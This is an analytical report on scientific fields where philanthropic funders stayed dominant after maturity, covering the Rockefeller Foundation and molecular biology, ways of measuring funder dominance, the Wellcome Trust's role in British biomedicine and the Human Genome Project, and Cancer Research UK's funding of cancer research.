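# Scientific fields where philanthropic funders stayed dominant after maturity

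## How governments usually take over from foundations, and what it means to stay dominant

Science philanthropy is private money that donors give for research without expecting a financial return. It comes from rich individuals, members of the public who give to medical charities, and foundations, many of which pay for their spending with returns on an endowment, a stock of invested assets. Foundations have often backed a young science when few others would. After the science produces results and trained people, a government or an industry begins to fund it with much larger sums, and the foundation becomes a minor funder or leaves.

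Six cases look like exceptions: the Wellcome Trust and Cancer Research UK in Britain; the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Gates Foundation and the private donors behind large optical telescopes in the United States; and the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark. How such exceptions come about matters now for AI safety (research and testing meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems) because very large new charitable funds with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic have entered the field.

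### Rockefeller and molecular biology

Private patrons funded fundamental research in the United States before the federal government did. The economist Fiona Murray recounts in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities* (2013) that for most of the nineteenth century the government paid for coastal and geological surveys, which had immediate uses, and left fundamental work in astronomy, chemistry and biology to merchants and industrialists. By 1925 at least a dozen large foundations sponsored academic research. In *The Management of Science* (1976), the historian Robert Kohler called the big foundations the most significant patrons of academic science before the Second World War. He noted that government and industry spent more, but they designed and carried out their own research, so they influenced university scientists mainly by employing graduates.

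The Rockefeller Foundation, founded in 1913, and two sister boards were the largest of these funders. Before 1932 the three appropriated $43.8 million for the natural sciences, according to a review by Warren Weaver in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report, 1958* (1958). Very little of this paid for particular pieces of research. Kohler found that 1.6% of the $16 million that one board, the International Education Board, gave to the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929 went directly to research; nearly all the rest paid for buildings and endowments. The officers favored this approach because critics already suspected the foundations of being a vested interest in disguise, and a gift to a whole university did not look like dictating to scientists.

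That policy stopped working before any government agency competed with it. By the mid-1920s universities had grown so much, partly on Rockefeller money, that a foundation with a fixed endowment could no longer influence all of academic science through capital grants and had to narrow its range. In 1932 the foundation hired Weaver, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, to run its natural sciences division on about $2 million a year. In 1933 its trustees adopted his plan to apply the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry to living matter. The division now chose fields first, then looked for leading people and institutions within them. Weaver worked out a plan, sought competent scientists to carry it out and oversaw a large part of chemistry and biology nationwide, a role Kohler calls "manager of science".

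Weaver coined the name "molecular biology" in 1938 for the resulting work. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the beneficiaries included Linus Pauling, who worked on chemical bonds, and George Beadle and Edward Tatum, who studied how genes govern metabolism. Between 1932 and the start of 1959, the Foundation appropriated $88.3 million for the whole programme. About $48.9 million went to experimental biology, and most of the rest went to agriculture.

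In 1938 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, awarded $140,000 in grants, according to NIH's *Obligations from Appropriations* (1998). Weaver's division alone had roughly fourteen times as much to give. NIH's grants were still only $142,000 in 1945, but they rose to $4.0 million in 1947, $15.5 million in 1949 and $28.1 million in 1950, which was fourteen times what Weaver had started with. In 1950 and 1951 together, NIH awarded more in grants than the Foundation spent on experimental biology in twenty-seven years. The comparison is rough, because NIH paid for medical research of every kind and Rockefeller's medical divisions had money of their own outside Weaver's budget, but no reasonable adjustment would cancel out a two-hundredfold rise in five years. Congress gave the cancer institute within NIH $18.9 million in 1950, according to NIH's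 *History of Congressional Appropriations, 1950*. The Congressional Research Service (2026) puts NIH's total funding in fiscal 2025 at $47.0 billion.

Weaver reported without complaint that the Foundation had "curtailed certain aspects" of its biology programme in the United States because large sums for biology had become available from NIH, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Atomic Energy Commission and the armed services. This followed from the Foundation's original reasons for funding the field. Dean Rusk, then its president, recalled in an introduction to Weaver's review that the trustees had picked the life sciences in 1933 partly because those sciences seemed to lack the public and financial support they deserved. By the early 1950s, the life sciences no longer lacked that support.

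Federal money was probably not the only cause, though. The Foundation had taken up agriculture in about 1942, years before NIH grants grew, and the Rockefeller Archive Center credits Weaver with planning the exit from experimental biology because he thought plant breeding could apply the new knowledge directly to reducing hunger. The usual succession therefore has two parts. The government outgrew the foundation, which the foundation could not have prevented, but the foundation also chose to leave when it could have stayed.

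Kohler sees Weaver's way of working as a forerunner of what directors at NSF and NIH could in theory do. In practice, the size of those agencies and their use of peer review left an individual director with much less discretion than Weaver had with $2 million.

### When a field counts as mature

Whether a foundation "stayed" dominant depends on when the field matured. A mature field has established journals, careers and training, and several independent funders. In *Molecules, Cells, and Life*, the historian Lily Kay uses similar signs to trace the growth of disciplines, including scientific societies, journals, departments and endowed chairs. By these signs, American biochemistry matured early. Most medical schools had a biochemistry programme or department by 1910, and the subject had its own journal and professional societies. Biophysics matured decades later. Laboratories worked on muscle,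 vision and radiation, but they published in scattered journals and shared techniques more than questions, and Kay does not count it as a proper discipline until well into the 1950s. Weaver called it "an orphan subject" in 1938 because able young physicists saw no reasonable chance of a permanent job in it.

Kay's list does not include funders, but the definition should, because otherwise the question about dominance has a trivial answer. A foundation may pay for nearly all of a field only because the field is too small to interest anyone else, in which case the usual succession has not started yet. The interesting cases are those in which other funders also pay and a private funder still keeps the lead.

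### Three measures of dominance

Staying dominant can mean several things. The obvious measure is budget share, the fraction of a field's yearly research spending that one funder or type of funder provides. Anyone with the accounts can check it. But foundations nearly always have a smaller share than a rich state, and budget share can mislead about who decides what the field does next.

Most research money in a given year is already committed. Grants run for several years, institutes have permanent staff, and instruments need maintenance whether or not anybody would build them again. A funder's share of the uncommitted money can therefore be very different from its share of the budget. Suppose a field spends 1,000 a year. The state gives 900, of which 855 renews old commitments, and a foundation gives 100, all of it uncommitted. The foundation provides only 10% of the budget, but it holds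 100 of the 145 that is uncommitted, or 69%, so a scientist with a new idea would do well to approach it first.

More generally, if the foundation spends *F* and the state spends *S*, and the fractions of their money still free are *f* and *s*, then

foundation's share of free money = *fF* / (*fF* + *sS*).

The result depends heavily on *f*, and the example sets *f* at its maximum. But foundations also have funding commitments, and an old one with many long-running grants and its own institutes may have little more freedom to redirect its money than a ministry has. Outsiders can rarely find out how much freedom a foundation has, because funders seldom publish their budgets in this form.

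Agenda-setting power is a funder's ability to decide which questions, people and facilities a field pursues, and it can exceed both of the shares above. Weaver used it by choosing people. Funders can also use it by paying for buildings, which can direct public money as well as private. Murray describes David Koch's gift of $100 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2007, half of it for a new cancer institute that would put biologists and engineers in the same building. The institute held a federal designation that entitled it to core funding from the National Cancer Institute, and its faculty had more than a hundred grants from federal agencies and foundations. Koch paid for the building and some of the projects, which influenced how federally funded scientists worked together.

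Sometimes government funding falls and the donor has to pay more. Paul Allen and Nathan Myhrvold, both formerly of Microsoft, gave more than $30 million from 2002 for a radio telescope array in California to search for signals from other civilisations. The array depended on NSF and the state of California for part of its running costs. In 2008 California reduced its funding because of budget deficits, and federal officials cut theirs because the array had missed its performance targets, so Allen had to put in more. A donor who builds a facility and expects others to run it can set its agenda only for as long as they agree.

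Rules are the least visible form of this power. Suppose a foundation requires its grantees to publish their data immediately, and a government agency then adds the same condition to its own grants. The foundation's rule now applies to research it didn't fund. None of this influence can be reduced to a number, so the evidence has to be historical and show that other funders or scientists changed course because of what the foundation did. Weaver thought even this was impossible to show for a research grant, which he called "an experiment without a control", because nobody can know what would have happened without the grant. That seems too strict for rules and buildings, which often leave a paper trail, but it is a fair warning about claims that a foundation "created" a field.

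In several of the six cases, philanthropic funders are dominant on one of these measures but not on another. For example, a charity may supply a small part of a nation's medical research budget and still decide where a new kind of laboratory is built, while another funder may pay for a large part of a field but mostly renew what it already supports. Saying that philanthropy "dominates" a science therefore means little without a stated measure.

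### How much of American science donors pay for

For science as a whole, budget share is the only one of the three measures with decent data, and estimates of it still differ by a factor of about four. Murray made the first serious attempt to estimate it. She studied the fifty American universities with the largest research spending and combined four sources: NSF's statistics on research expenditure, a survey of gifts to universities, a database of foundation grants drawn from tax returns, and a newspaper's list of major individual gifts. NSF's breakdown of university research money by origin has no category for philanthropy, so Murray added together two categories that other scholars had mostly ignored: "other" funds, which are largely grants from foundations and health charities, and "institutional" funds, which universities spend on research from their own resources.

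By this definition, philanthropy supplied 27% of research spending in 2009, which Murray rounds to "almost 30%". It consisted of about $2.4 billion of "other" money and $4.3 billion of institutional money. The federal government provided $15 billion, industry $1.7 billion and the states $1.5 billion. Philanthropy had also kept pace with the rapid growth of federal funding since 2000.

The weak point in Murray's estimate is that it counts institutional funds as philanthropy. She includes them because much of the money comes from past gifts and endowment income, but she says it derives from gifts only "in part", and the category also covers overhead costs that universities failed to recover from their sponsors. She calls her total a lower bound because it leaves out smaller universities and independent hospitals, but for the universities it does cover, it looks more like an upper bound. Without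 the institutional funds, the share drops to just under 10%. This narrower figure may be the better guide to who sets agendas, because a university spending the income from a 1950 gift is following its own plans and not a living donor's.

Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2024), in *Mapping philanthropic support of science*, studied funding from the givers' side using the yearly tax forms of US nonprofit organisations, which the tax authority has begun to release in machine-readable form. They processed more than 3.6 million forms from 685,397 organisations, covering 2010 to 2019. They selected the organisations that perform or fund research, used machine learning to match recipients' names, and identified 926,124 grants worth $208 billion. In the later years, the grants totalled about $30 billion a year, similar to NIH's own awards.

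The $30 billion went to institutions that do research, but universities also use donations for teaching, dormitories and scholarships. Grants explicitly for research or health came to nearly $4 billion a year. The figures also undercount giving, because the forms omit gifts from living individuals and from the roughly one-fifth of foundations that still filed on paper. The upward trend in the raw data partly reflects the spread of electronic filing, but among organisations with returns for every year from 2013 to 2018, giving rose by 38%.

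A third estimate lies between these sums. *Science, Philanthropy, and American Leadership* (Conn, Cowhey and colleagues, 2023) puts philanthropic research funding at universities and nonprofit institutes at $21.5 billion in 2021, roughly 42% of the corresponding federal figure. The percentage also depends on which federal total is used for comparison. *Science Philanthropy's Implications for American Leadership in Innovation* (Conn, Cowhey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the federal government spent $97 billion on basic and applied research in 2022, and $21.5 billion is 22% of that. On any of these counts, donors provide a substantial share of American science funding, but far less than half.

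The tax forms also offer evidence on how freely foundations move their money. Shekhtman and colleagues found that 69% of funding relationships continued the following year, and that those that had lasted seven years had a nearly 90% chance of lasting another. The typical amount given was about the same in the seventh year as in the first. NSF kept more of its recipients from one year to the next (78%), but fewer over nine years (32%, compared with 40% for the foundations).

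Applying those one-year rates to the invented field above weakens its lesson. If 69 of the foundation's 100 goes to renewing old ties, 31 is free, and the foundation's share of the free money falls from 69% to 41%. If the state also renews only 78% of its 900, leaving 198 free, the foundation's share is about 14%, not much above its share of the total budget. The substitution is crude, because a university that receives a grant for a new project from an old donor counts as a repeat. But it suggests that a foundation has more influence over new work than its size implies only where the state's money is unusually committed or the foundation's is unusually free.

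### Whether donors fill gaps or follow public money

Weaver went where public money was not. Most present-day donors do something else. Murray compared individual gifts to science of more than $10 million, averaged over 2005 to 2011, with federal spending on academic research in 2008:

| Field | Share of federal money | Share of large gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 35% | 57% |
| Life sciences | 26% | 15% |
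| Engineering and architecture | 15% | 12% |
| Physical sciences, mathematics and computing | 14% | 4% |
| Energy and environment | 6% | 4% |
| Social science | 5% | 8% |

Medicine receives more federal research funding than any other field, and donors favour it even more strongly. Physics and chemistry get very little from donors. Murray concludes that donors generally follow the government's pattern but lean further towards practical research.

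A field can have billions of dollars and still neglect a particular disease, as donors to medicine would probably point out and Murray acknowledges. Malaria research falls under medicine or the life sciences in such a table, which hides how little governments had put into it before the Gates Foundation dramatically raised the total. Human embryonic stem cell research is another of her exceptions. After the Bush administration restricted federal funding for it in 2001, scientists at Harvard turned to private donors and raised about $40 million in under two years for a new institute.

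The tax data show the same pattern as Murray's table, but at the level of institutions. Shekhtman and colleagues found that the amount a university or institute receives from philanthropy correlates highly with what it receives from NSF. Donors also favor local recipients. About 35% of grants go to recipients in the donor's own state, compared with 5% in a model that shuffled the grants at random. Even large foundations with a declared scientific mission gave on average 30% of their funds in-state. Donors don't reliably make up for government cuts either. Arizona and Louisiana both made deep cuts to their public universities. Gifts to Arizona's university foundations grew considerably, along with the state's economy, while in Louisiana, where the economy stagnated, gifts to the main state university's foundation stayed flat. Two states are weak evidence, but in both, giving followed local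 wealth rather than need.

Other funders had lasting reasons to hold back from malaria, whose patients are poor, and from stem cell research, which faced a political prohibition. Scientific success does not remove either reason. By contrast, the neglect of biology that drew Rockefeller into the field in the 1930s ended within a few years of the war.

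## The Wellcome Trust in British biomedicine and genomics

Governments neglected malaria, but the British state has funded medical research continuously since 1913, through the body that became the Medical Research Council (MRC). The Wellcome Trust, a charity founded in 1936 and now usually called Wellcome, was for decades the smaller funder, but it later became rich enough to spend more in total than the MRC does. All its money comes from an investment portfolio, which was worth £39.9 billion in September 2025 according to Wellcome's *Annual Financial Report* (2026).

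### From one drug company to a portfolio

Henry Wellcome was an American pharmaceutical salesman who founded a drug company in London in 1880 with a fellow American, Silas Burroughs. He became the sole owner after Burroughs died. When Wellcome died in 1936, his will left all the shares to a new charitable trust, which was to spend the profits on medical research. *Hard Sell* (Deer, 1994), a critical investigation for *The Sunday Times*, quotes a memorandum that Wellcome left with the will. The memorandum called for "frequent consultations" between the trust and the company and predicted that joint research would open up new fields for enterprise.

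For a long time the Trust had little profit to give away. In *The Wellcome Trust at Fifty*, a review of the Trust's official history, Warren mentions tax claims and poor management of the company during the first twenty years. According to Wellcome's own history, a small board read every application for the first thirty years and paid mostly for laboratories and academic posts, especially in pharmacology and tropical medicine. In 1967 the Trust began to concentrate on individual researchers, which brought in many more applications and required a larger staff.

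The company recovered by inventing drugs. Its chemists developed the first treatment for leukaemia, a drug that made organ transplants safer, acyclovir for herpes, and AZT, the first approved drug for HIV. By the 1980s the charity owned all of a valuable business and little else. Its wealth grew tenfold in about six years (*Nice run, Roger*, The Spectator, 1992), but nearly all of it depended on one company's share price.

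The trustees sold the company in three steps, first floating about a quarter of it on the stock market. Wellcome's timeline dates the flotation to 1985, but the bankers' report on pricing the shares, listed in Wellcome Collection's *The Wellcome Trust Flotation Dossier Volume 25*, is from 8 January 1986, so most of the preparation took place in 1985 and the sale in 1986.

The trustees then had to settle what Henry Wellcome's will allowed, and they asked the High Court for a general power to sell. The court let them reduce their holding from 73.6% to 25%, as reported in The Pharma Letter's *WELLCOME SELL-OFF SANCTIONED* (1992). In July 1992 they sold 270 million shares at £8 each. According to The Independent, this raised £2.2 billion and cut the stake to 39.7%. Critics attacked the sale, but after a brief rise the shares fell steadily because governments and insurers in the United States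 and Europe were pressing for cheaper drugs. By then the chairman, Roger Gibbs, had invested all the proceeds in shares of other large companies, many of them bought while the market was falling.

The last step came in 1995, when the rival drug maker Glaxo bid £9.4 billion for the whole company and the Trust accepted. Times Higher Education expected the Trust to receive about £3.5 billion, £1 billion of it in cash and the rest in shares in the merged business. The Trust therefore kept a small interest in drug making. By 1999 it held 4.7% of Glaxo Wellcome and had total assets of £12 billion, according to Guinness World Records' *Largest medical charity*.

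### What selling the company changed

The first effect was on yearly income. Growing drug companies tend to keep their profits for research and pay small dividends relative to their share price, so a charity that lives on dividends can be very rich and still have little to spend. By moving £2.2 billion into companies that paid out more, the trustees raised the Trust's income without increasing its wealth. The Independent's *Trust hopes to end 'brain drain'*, published days after the 1992 sale, predicted that the Trust would have about £220 million for the following year, double what it had before, and would become a powerful rival to public funding.

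The sale also protected the Trust against the failure of any one business. A drug company depends on patents that expire and on trials that may fail, while research institutes need money for decades. The trustees bought into private companies, hedge funds and property, including The Co-operative Group's farms for £249 million. Since 1985 the portfolio has returned 13.2% a year. Diversification reduces risk but doesn't by itself produce high returns, so that rate also owes something to skill and to four good decades for shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, however, became even richer by keeping control of its company.

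At its present size, the endowment can earn more in a good year than a British research council spends in a decade. In the year to September 2021, the portfolio returned 34.5%. Wellcome (2022) reported that the Trust's total funds rose from £27.8 billion to £36.3 billion, after £1.2 billion of charitable spending. The rise was fourteen times the MRC's core budget for 2025/26. The following year the portfolio lost 5.9% after inflation, yet charitable spending increased. A government agency has no such reserve and has to ask the Treasury for money at every spending review.

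The Trust spent £1.9 billion in 2024/25 and ended the year with £35.7 billion. Its payout rate (charitable spending divided by assets) was 5.4%, while its portfolio returned 11.7% a year over the preceding decade. As long as returns exceed the payout rate and inflation combined, the Trust can spend more each year and still grow.

### Spending beside the Medical Research Council

Journalists in the 1990s disagreed about whether the Trust had overtaken the MRC. Deer wrote in February 1994 that the Trust gave institutions more than the MRC did, and put its giving at over £400 million a year. A year later, Times Higher Education put the Trust's expected spending on medical research at £156 million, compared with the £246 million the MRC had spent the year before.

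The lower figure fits the Trust's income much better. The Independent put that income at about £220 million a year in this period, which could not have supported grants of £400 million every year. The higher figure may include a one-off £400 million that, according to Times Higher Education, the Trust had recently spent on a Burroughs Wellcome centre in the United States. Including that sum would have put the Trust's total well above the MRC's. The Trust's ordinary research spending was still lower than the MRC's in 1994.

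By 1999 the Trust was probably spending more than the MRC. Guinness World Records gives the Trust's annual expenditure that year as £400 million, and the MRC's spending would have had to grow by 63% in about five years to match it. The Trust therefore most likely overtook the MRC in total spending between 1995 and 1999. Only the audited accounts of both bodies for those years could fix the date, and even then the answer would depend on what counts as spending. The Trust records the full value of a multi-year grant when it is awarded. In 2023/24 it reported charitable expenditure of £1.6 billion but paid out £1.1 billion in cash, according to Wellcome (2024).

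The Trust spends more than the MRC, but the latest figures exaggerate the difference. The Trust's charitable expenditure was £1,916 million in 2024/25, while UKRI (2025), the public agency that now contains the MRC, gave the MRC a core budget of £602 million for 2025/26. MRC scientists also draw on UKRI's shared funds, including £773 million for training and fellowships across all subjects. In 2017/18, before UKRI absorbed the MRC's figures into its own accounts, the MRC's gross research expenditure was £814 million. The Trust spent £1.1 billion in 2019/20, 35% more than the MRC's 2017/18 figure.

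But the Trust spends much of its money outside Britain. It has supported research units in Thailand since 1979, Kenya since 1989, Vietnam since 1991 and Malawi since 1995. The fairest comparison for British science therefore counts only money spent in Britain. The UKCRC Health Research Analysis Forum's *UK Health Research Analysis Report 2022*, which the MRC compiled from funders' own records, provides those figures. The table gives direct research awards at 2022 prices.

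| Year | MRC | Wellcome | Wellcome as a share of the MRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004/05 | £477m | £312m | 65% |
| 2009/10 | £733m | £428m | 58% |
| 2014 | £737m | £432m | 59% |
| 2018 | £734m | £565m | 77% |
| 2022 | £713m | £451m | 63% |

The Trust did not spend more on research in Britain than the MRC in any of these years. The gap in 2022 narrows if support for buildings, institutes and shared equipment is included, with the Trust spending £640 million and the MRC £767 million. The health department spent more than either, at £1,144 million. The Trust accounted for about 15% of the £4.17 billion spent by all the public and charitable funders in the analysis. Its share of spending on all British health research, half of which companies carry out, was 6%.

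The Trust's share is larger in discovery research, where it concentrates its funding. The health department pays mainly for clinical research and studies of health services, and leaves research on normal biology and the causes of disease mostly to the research councils and charities. Direct awards for those two kinds of work came to £1,242 million in 2022. In an older breakdown of the Trust's grants, about nine-tenths of the money went to these areas. If that proportion still held, the Trust would have supplied about a third of the funding for British discovery research in medicine. The MRC, with about four-fifths of its awards in the same areas, would have supplied a little under half. These estimates are rough because the Trust has since taken on more applied goals, but they explain why the Trust is a much more important funder for laboratory biologists in Britain than the national totals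 suggest.

The MRC also has less room to change direction than might be expected from its budget. Of its £814 million in 2017/18, £380 million went on grants to researchers in universities and other organisations, according to UKRI's *MRC spending and accountability*. Another £344 million went to its own units and institutes, to units inside universities and to partner institutes, most of which have permanent staff. The Trust also has standing commitments, the largest in genomics.

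### The Sanger Centre and the human genome

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read all three billion letters of human DNA, began in 1990. The United States government started it and remained its biggest funder. The Trust joined in 1990, and in 1992 it set up the Sanger Centre near Cambridge with the MRC to do about a sixth of the sequencing, according to Wellcome's *About us*. The earlier sale of July 1992 probably made the centre possible, because it doubled the Trust's income that year, although Wellcome's history credits the completed sale of the company in 1995.

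The Trust paid to expand a programme that had already been tested with British and American public money. The centre's first director, John Sulston, came from the MRC's Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, where he had mapped the genome of a nematode worm with Robert Waterston's NIH-funded group in St Louis. In the early 1990s an American investor tried to recruit both men for a sequencing company. The Trust's offer let Sulston stay in Britain and work on a scale that the MRC alone would have struggled to afford.

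In February 1996 the Trust sponsored a meeting in Bermuda at which the main sequencing centres and their funders agreed how to share data. Under the resulting Bermuda Principles, each centre would put stretches of sequence longer than about a thousand letters into public databases automatically, preferably within 24 hours, and would submit finished sequence at once. Until then, American guidelines had allowed scientists up to six months. The new rule stopped laboratories from holding back data to get ahead in finding genes, and it made patents on raw sequence harder to obtain, because anything already public is no longer new. The NIH genome institute soon wrote rapid release into its grant policy.

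This is a clear case of a private funder shaping rules that then governed public money, although the Trust did not invent the idea. Sulston and Waterston, funded by government grants, had shared their worm data freely for years, and they were the idea's main advocates in Bermuda. The Trust still mattered a good deal, because it brought the funders together and was ready to make the rule a condition of its own support.

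The Trust's speed mattered more two years later. In May 1998 the American scientist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for about $300 million. Celera planned to sell subscriptions to its database and to patent some of the genes it found. The public project was due to finish in 2005, and at a hearing in June members of Congress asked American officials why taxpayers should pay for something a company would deliver sooner.

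The Trust had raised its commitment to the Sanger Centre within days of Venter's announcement, to about £205 million, roughly double the previous figure, and the centre took on a third of the genome instead of a sixth. The American agencies then brought forward their timetable and concentrated production in a few large centres. The public project and Venter's company announced drafts together in June 2000. The public project declared the sequence essentially complete in 2003, with nearly a third of it sequenced at the Sanger Centre.

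The US government paid for most of the rest. NIH and the Department of Energy spent about $2.7 billion (in 1991 dollars) on the project. That sum covered the Energy Department's own sequencing centre in California and the large centres at the Whitehead Institute, Washington University and Baylor College of Medicine. It also paid for early maps of the chromosomes, better sequencing machines, the genomes of simpler organisms, the public database GenBank and research on the ethics of genetics. French, German, Japanese and Chinese centres sequenced smaller portions.

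The Trust was therefore a minority funder of the project. At the exchange rate of the time, its £205 million was worth around $340 million, about an eighth of the American total, though the two sums cover different work and years. But no legislature could take the Trust's money away. The American agencies might well have kept the project going without it, since they had invested heavily and many scientists distrusted Celera's plan. Still, the project was much easier to defend in Congress when its largest foreign partner had just doubled its stake than it would have been if its partners were waiting to see what the Americans would do.

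Sequencing became cheaper after 2003, and other funders entered the field on a large scale. In 2013 the British government created a company, Genomics England, to sequence the genomes of National Health Service patients. A £200 million project to sequence the genomes of all half a million volunteers in the UK Biobank study began in 2019. Four drug companies paid half, and UKRI and the Trust paid a quarter each. The Sanger Institute, as the centre is now called, shared the sequencing with an Icelandic company. By then the Trust could play a large part in British genomics without paying for most of it, because it owned one of the few places that could do the work. It owned the institute through a subsidiary charity, Genome Research Limited, which has run it from the start.

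### Power without voters

In 1994, Deer alleged that the Trust had a conflict of interest. It paid thousands of doctors and scientists, and its income came from the profits of a company that wanted them to think well of its drugs. He found that 19 of the 21 members of the government's drug safety committee received Wellcome money or worked at institutions that did. He also described several scientists who had helped develop the company's products and had at some point received support from the Trust. When he asked whether applicants might hesitate to criticise the drugs, the Trust's director, Bridget Ogilvie, declined to comment.

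None of this is evidence that the Trust traded grants for favours, and Deer wrote that nobody was suggesting impropriety by the scientists he named. By 1994 the Trust supported so many British medical schools that almost any committee of experts would have had ties to it. One of Deer's own examples suggests the opposite of favouritism. The charity refused further money to a scientist who had assigned an important product to the company, and the scientist believed lawyers had advised this. The structure was still a bad one, because outsiders couldn't tell whether a judgement that suited the company was independent. The 1995 sale removed the problem. The trustees had obtained the power to sell most of their shares in 1992, two years before Deer published his articles, although an introduction to them on his site presents the break-up as following his reporting.

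The sale also increased concern about the Trust's power. Colin Dollery, then dean of medicine at London University, told Times Higher Education in 1995 that the Trust would have "immense power" and that its decisions on large initiatives would shape research across the country. He thought it would have to behave almost like a government agency, and he expected it to do so responsibly. Others complained that the Trust did not fund cancer research, which by then had large charities of its own. A director at one of them said this had always dismayed his organisation when good applications were failing for lack of money.

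Unlike a government agency, which answers to ministers and Parliament, the Trust answers to the Charity Commission. The Commission can act if the Trust breaks charity law or strays from its purposes, but it has no say in which scientific subjects the Trust studies. The Trust's sole trustee is a company whose governors choose their own successors, and it doesn't depend on public donations. It publishes audited accounts and grant figures, so outsiders can see what it did, but they can't make it do something else. Scientists also have limited bargaining power. According to Wellcome's *Grant funding data for 2024/25*, the Trust received 4,289 applications and made 711 awards that year.

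The Trust says this independence makes it useful. When Wellcome announced its 2024/25 results, its chair, Julia Gillard, credited the investment portfolio with making it "truly independent" and able to fund ambitious projects around the world. The genome project is the strongest evidence for this view. The Trust's long support for research units in Africa and Asia also supports it, since few British ministers would have protected those units through every budget cut. Its ordinary grants are weaker evidence, because the Trust and the MRC have mostly paid for similar kinds of biology, often in the same universities.

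The Trust again moved early on publishing rules. From October 2005 it required scientists with new grants to put their papers in a free online archive within six months of publication. The MRC followed with a similar rule in 2006. NIH only asked its grantees to do this until 2008, when Congress made it compulsory with a twelve-month limit. The Trust later joined Plan S, an alliance of funders that demanded free access on the day of publication, and applied that standard from 2021, a year before UKRI did. Although the Trust required free access before these public agencies did, it probably brought forward a change that was already on its way, since a House of Commons committee had recommended free archives for publicly funded papers in 2004.

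More recently, Wellcome has tried to influence laws as well as fund research. For over thirty years it supported research in Newcastle that led to mitochondrial donation, an IVF technique that uses part of a donor's egg to prevent inherited disease. According to Wellcome's summary of its 2025 report, it also organised the public discussion that preceded a change in British law, and then supported the clinical trial. Eight healthy babies have been born in Britain as a result. Parliament voted on the technique in 2015, which was a real check on a private funder's influence. Wellcome also funds a project to build a synthetic human chromosome, described in the same summary, but Parliament has held no such vote on it.

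A gradual move from one kind of research to another is the hardest change to hold anyone responsible for. The Trust's direct awards in Britain fell by £114 million in real terms between 2018 and 2022, while British funding for basic biology and the causes of disease fell by £207 million. The UKCRC Health Research Analysis Forum suggests that the pandemic had weakened charities' capacity to pay. That explanation fits charities that depend on donations, but not the Trust, whose total spending rose and whose endowment had just had its best year in decades. Some of the fall may come from changes in how funders classify awards. Any real decline reflects a choice by the governors, who have widened the Trust's aims to include mental health, infectious disease, and climate and health around the world.

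Discovery research remains Wellcome's largest area of spending, at £910 million in one recent year, according to its press release. The governors plan to spend £16 billion in the ten years to 2032 and had spent £5.2 billion of it after three. The remaining £10.8 billion is about £1.5 billion a year, a fifth less than Wellcome spent in 2024/25, though the governors could raise the total if returns are good.

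## Cancer Research UK and research paid for by public donations

Cancer Research UK is the largest funder of cancer research in Britain outside industry, but it has no endowment comparable to Wellcome's. According to its *Annual report and accounts 2025/26*, it received £696 million in the year to March 2026, of which only £8 million came from investments and other minor sources. It has to raise nearly all the rest each year, mostly from the public.

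### Two charities and a merger

The Imperial Cancer Research Fund and the Cancer Research Campaign merged to form Cancer Research UK in February 2002. The royal colleges of physicians and surgeons had founded the Imperial Fund in 1902, and it spent most of its money on its own laboratories. The Campaign began in 1923 as the British Empire Cancer Campaign and mainly gave grants to scientists in universities and hospitals. The two charities competed for the same donors until the merger. Cancer Research UK's *Annual report and accounts 2021/22* (2022) marked twenty years of the merged charity and 120 years of discoveries, counting from the founding of the Imperial Fund.

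Cancer research was a mature field well before the Imperial Cancer Research Fund and the Cancer Research Campaign merged to form Cancer Research UK in 2002. The Medical Research Council had funded the field for decades, and Paul Nurse and Tim Hunt of the Imperial Cancer Research Fund had just shared a Nobel Prize for work on how cells control their division. The merged charity inherited the Fund's institutes and the Campaign's grants, and it still pays for both.

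### Where the money comes from

Civil Society's *Record income at Cancer Research UK, as legacies rise by £57m* (2025) breaks down the charity's income of £735 million for the year to March 2025.

| Source | Income | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts in wills | £288m | 39% |
| Donations | £191m | 26% |
| Shops and other trading | £135m | 18% |
| Royalties and grants | £59m | 8% |
| Fundraising events | £52m | 7% |
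| Investments and other income | £11m | 1% |

Gifts in wills to Cancer Research UK rose by a quarter in 2024/25. Total income then fell by 5% in 2025/26, which the charity's *2025/26 in review* (2026) attributes to unusually large legacies and philanthropic gifts the year before. Legacies were still the largest source of income. The charity spent £755 million that year and covered the planned deficit from its reserves.

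The shops contribute much less than they take in. Trading brought in £140 million in 2025/26 but cost £141 million, partly because the charity had begun a five-year programme to make trading more profitable. The charity also spent £140 million on generating funds and raised £483 million, a cost of 29p for each pound raised. The charity reports 25p, which fits the accounts if royalties and investment income count as money raised.

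Royalties work a little like an endowment, except that the patents behind them expire. The charity earned £65 million in 2025/26 from licensing discoveries and passed £8 million on to others who had helped make them. The year before, its income from abiraterone, a prostate cancer drug, had fallen by £10 million.

The state gives the charity very little money directly. Government grants came to £1.5 million in 2024/25, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history CANCER RESEARCH UK*. But the state also subsidises donations through the tax system, since gifts in wills are free of inheritance tax and charities can reclaim the basic-rate income tax on many donations.

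Cancer is also so common that most families eventually have a reason to give, even though treatment has improved. This is probably a bigger reason for the charity's lasting success than anything about how it is organised.

### How much of British cancer research it pays for

The UK Clinical Research Collaboration's *UK Health Research Analysis 2022* (2023) reports that public bodies and charities spent £469 million on direct awards for cancer research in Britain in 2022. Charities provided £321 million of this, and Cancer Research UK alone provided £223 million, or 48% of the total.

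That percentage excludes companies, foreign funders, and spending on buildings and shared facilities, which nobody can assign to a disease. Cancer received 17% of direct awards. If it also received 17% of the £10.1 billion that Britain spent on all health research, its total would be about £1.7 billion. Cancer Research UK's £303 million, including infrastructure, would be roughly 18% of that. The true share is probably lower, because drug companies invest heavily in cancer research.

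The charity's lead has also narrowed. At 2022 prices, its direct awards fell by a fifth, from £290 million in 2014 to £232 million in 2022. Its share of direct cancer funding was about 60% in 2014 by the same method. Some of the fall in that share since then is an artefact, because the later surveys covered many more small charities.

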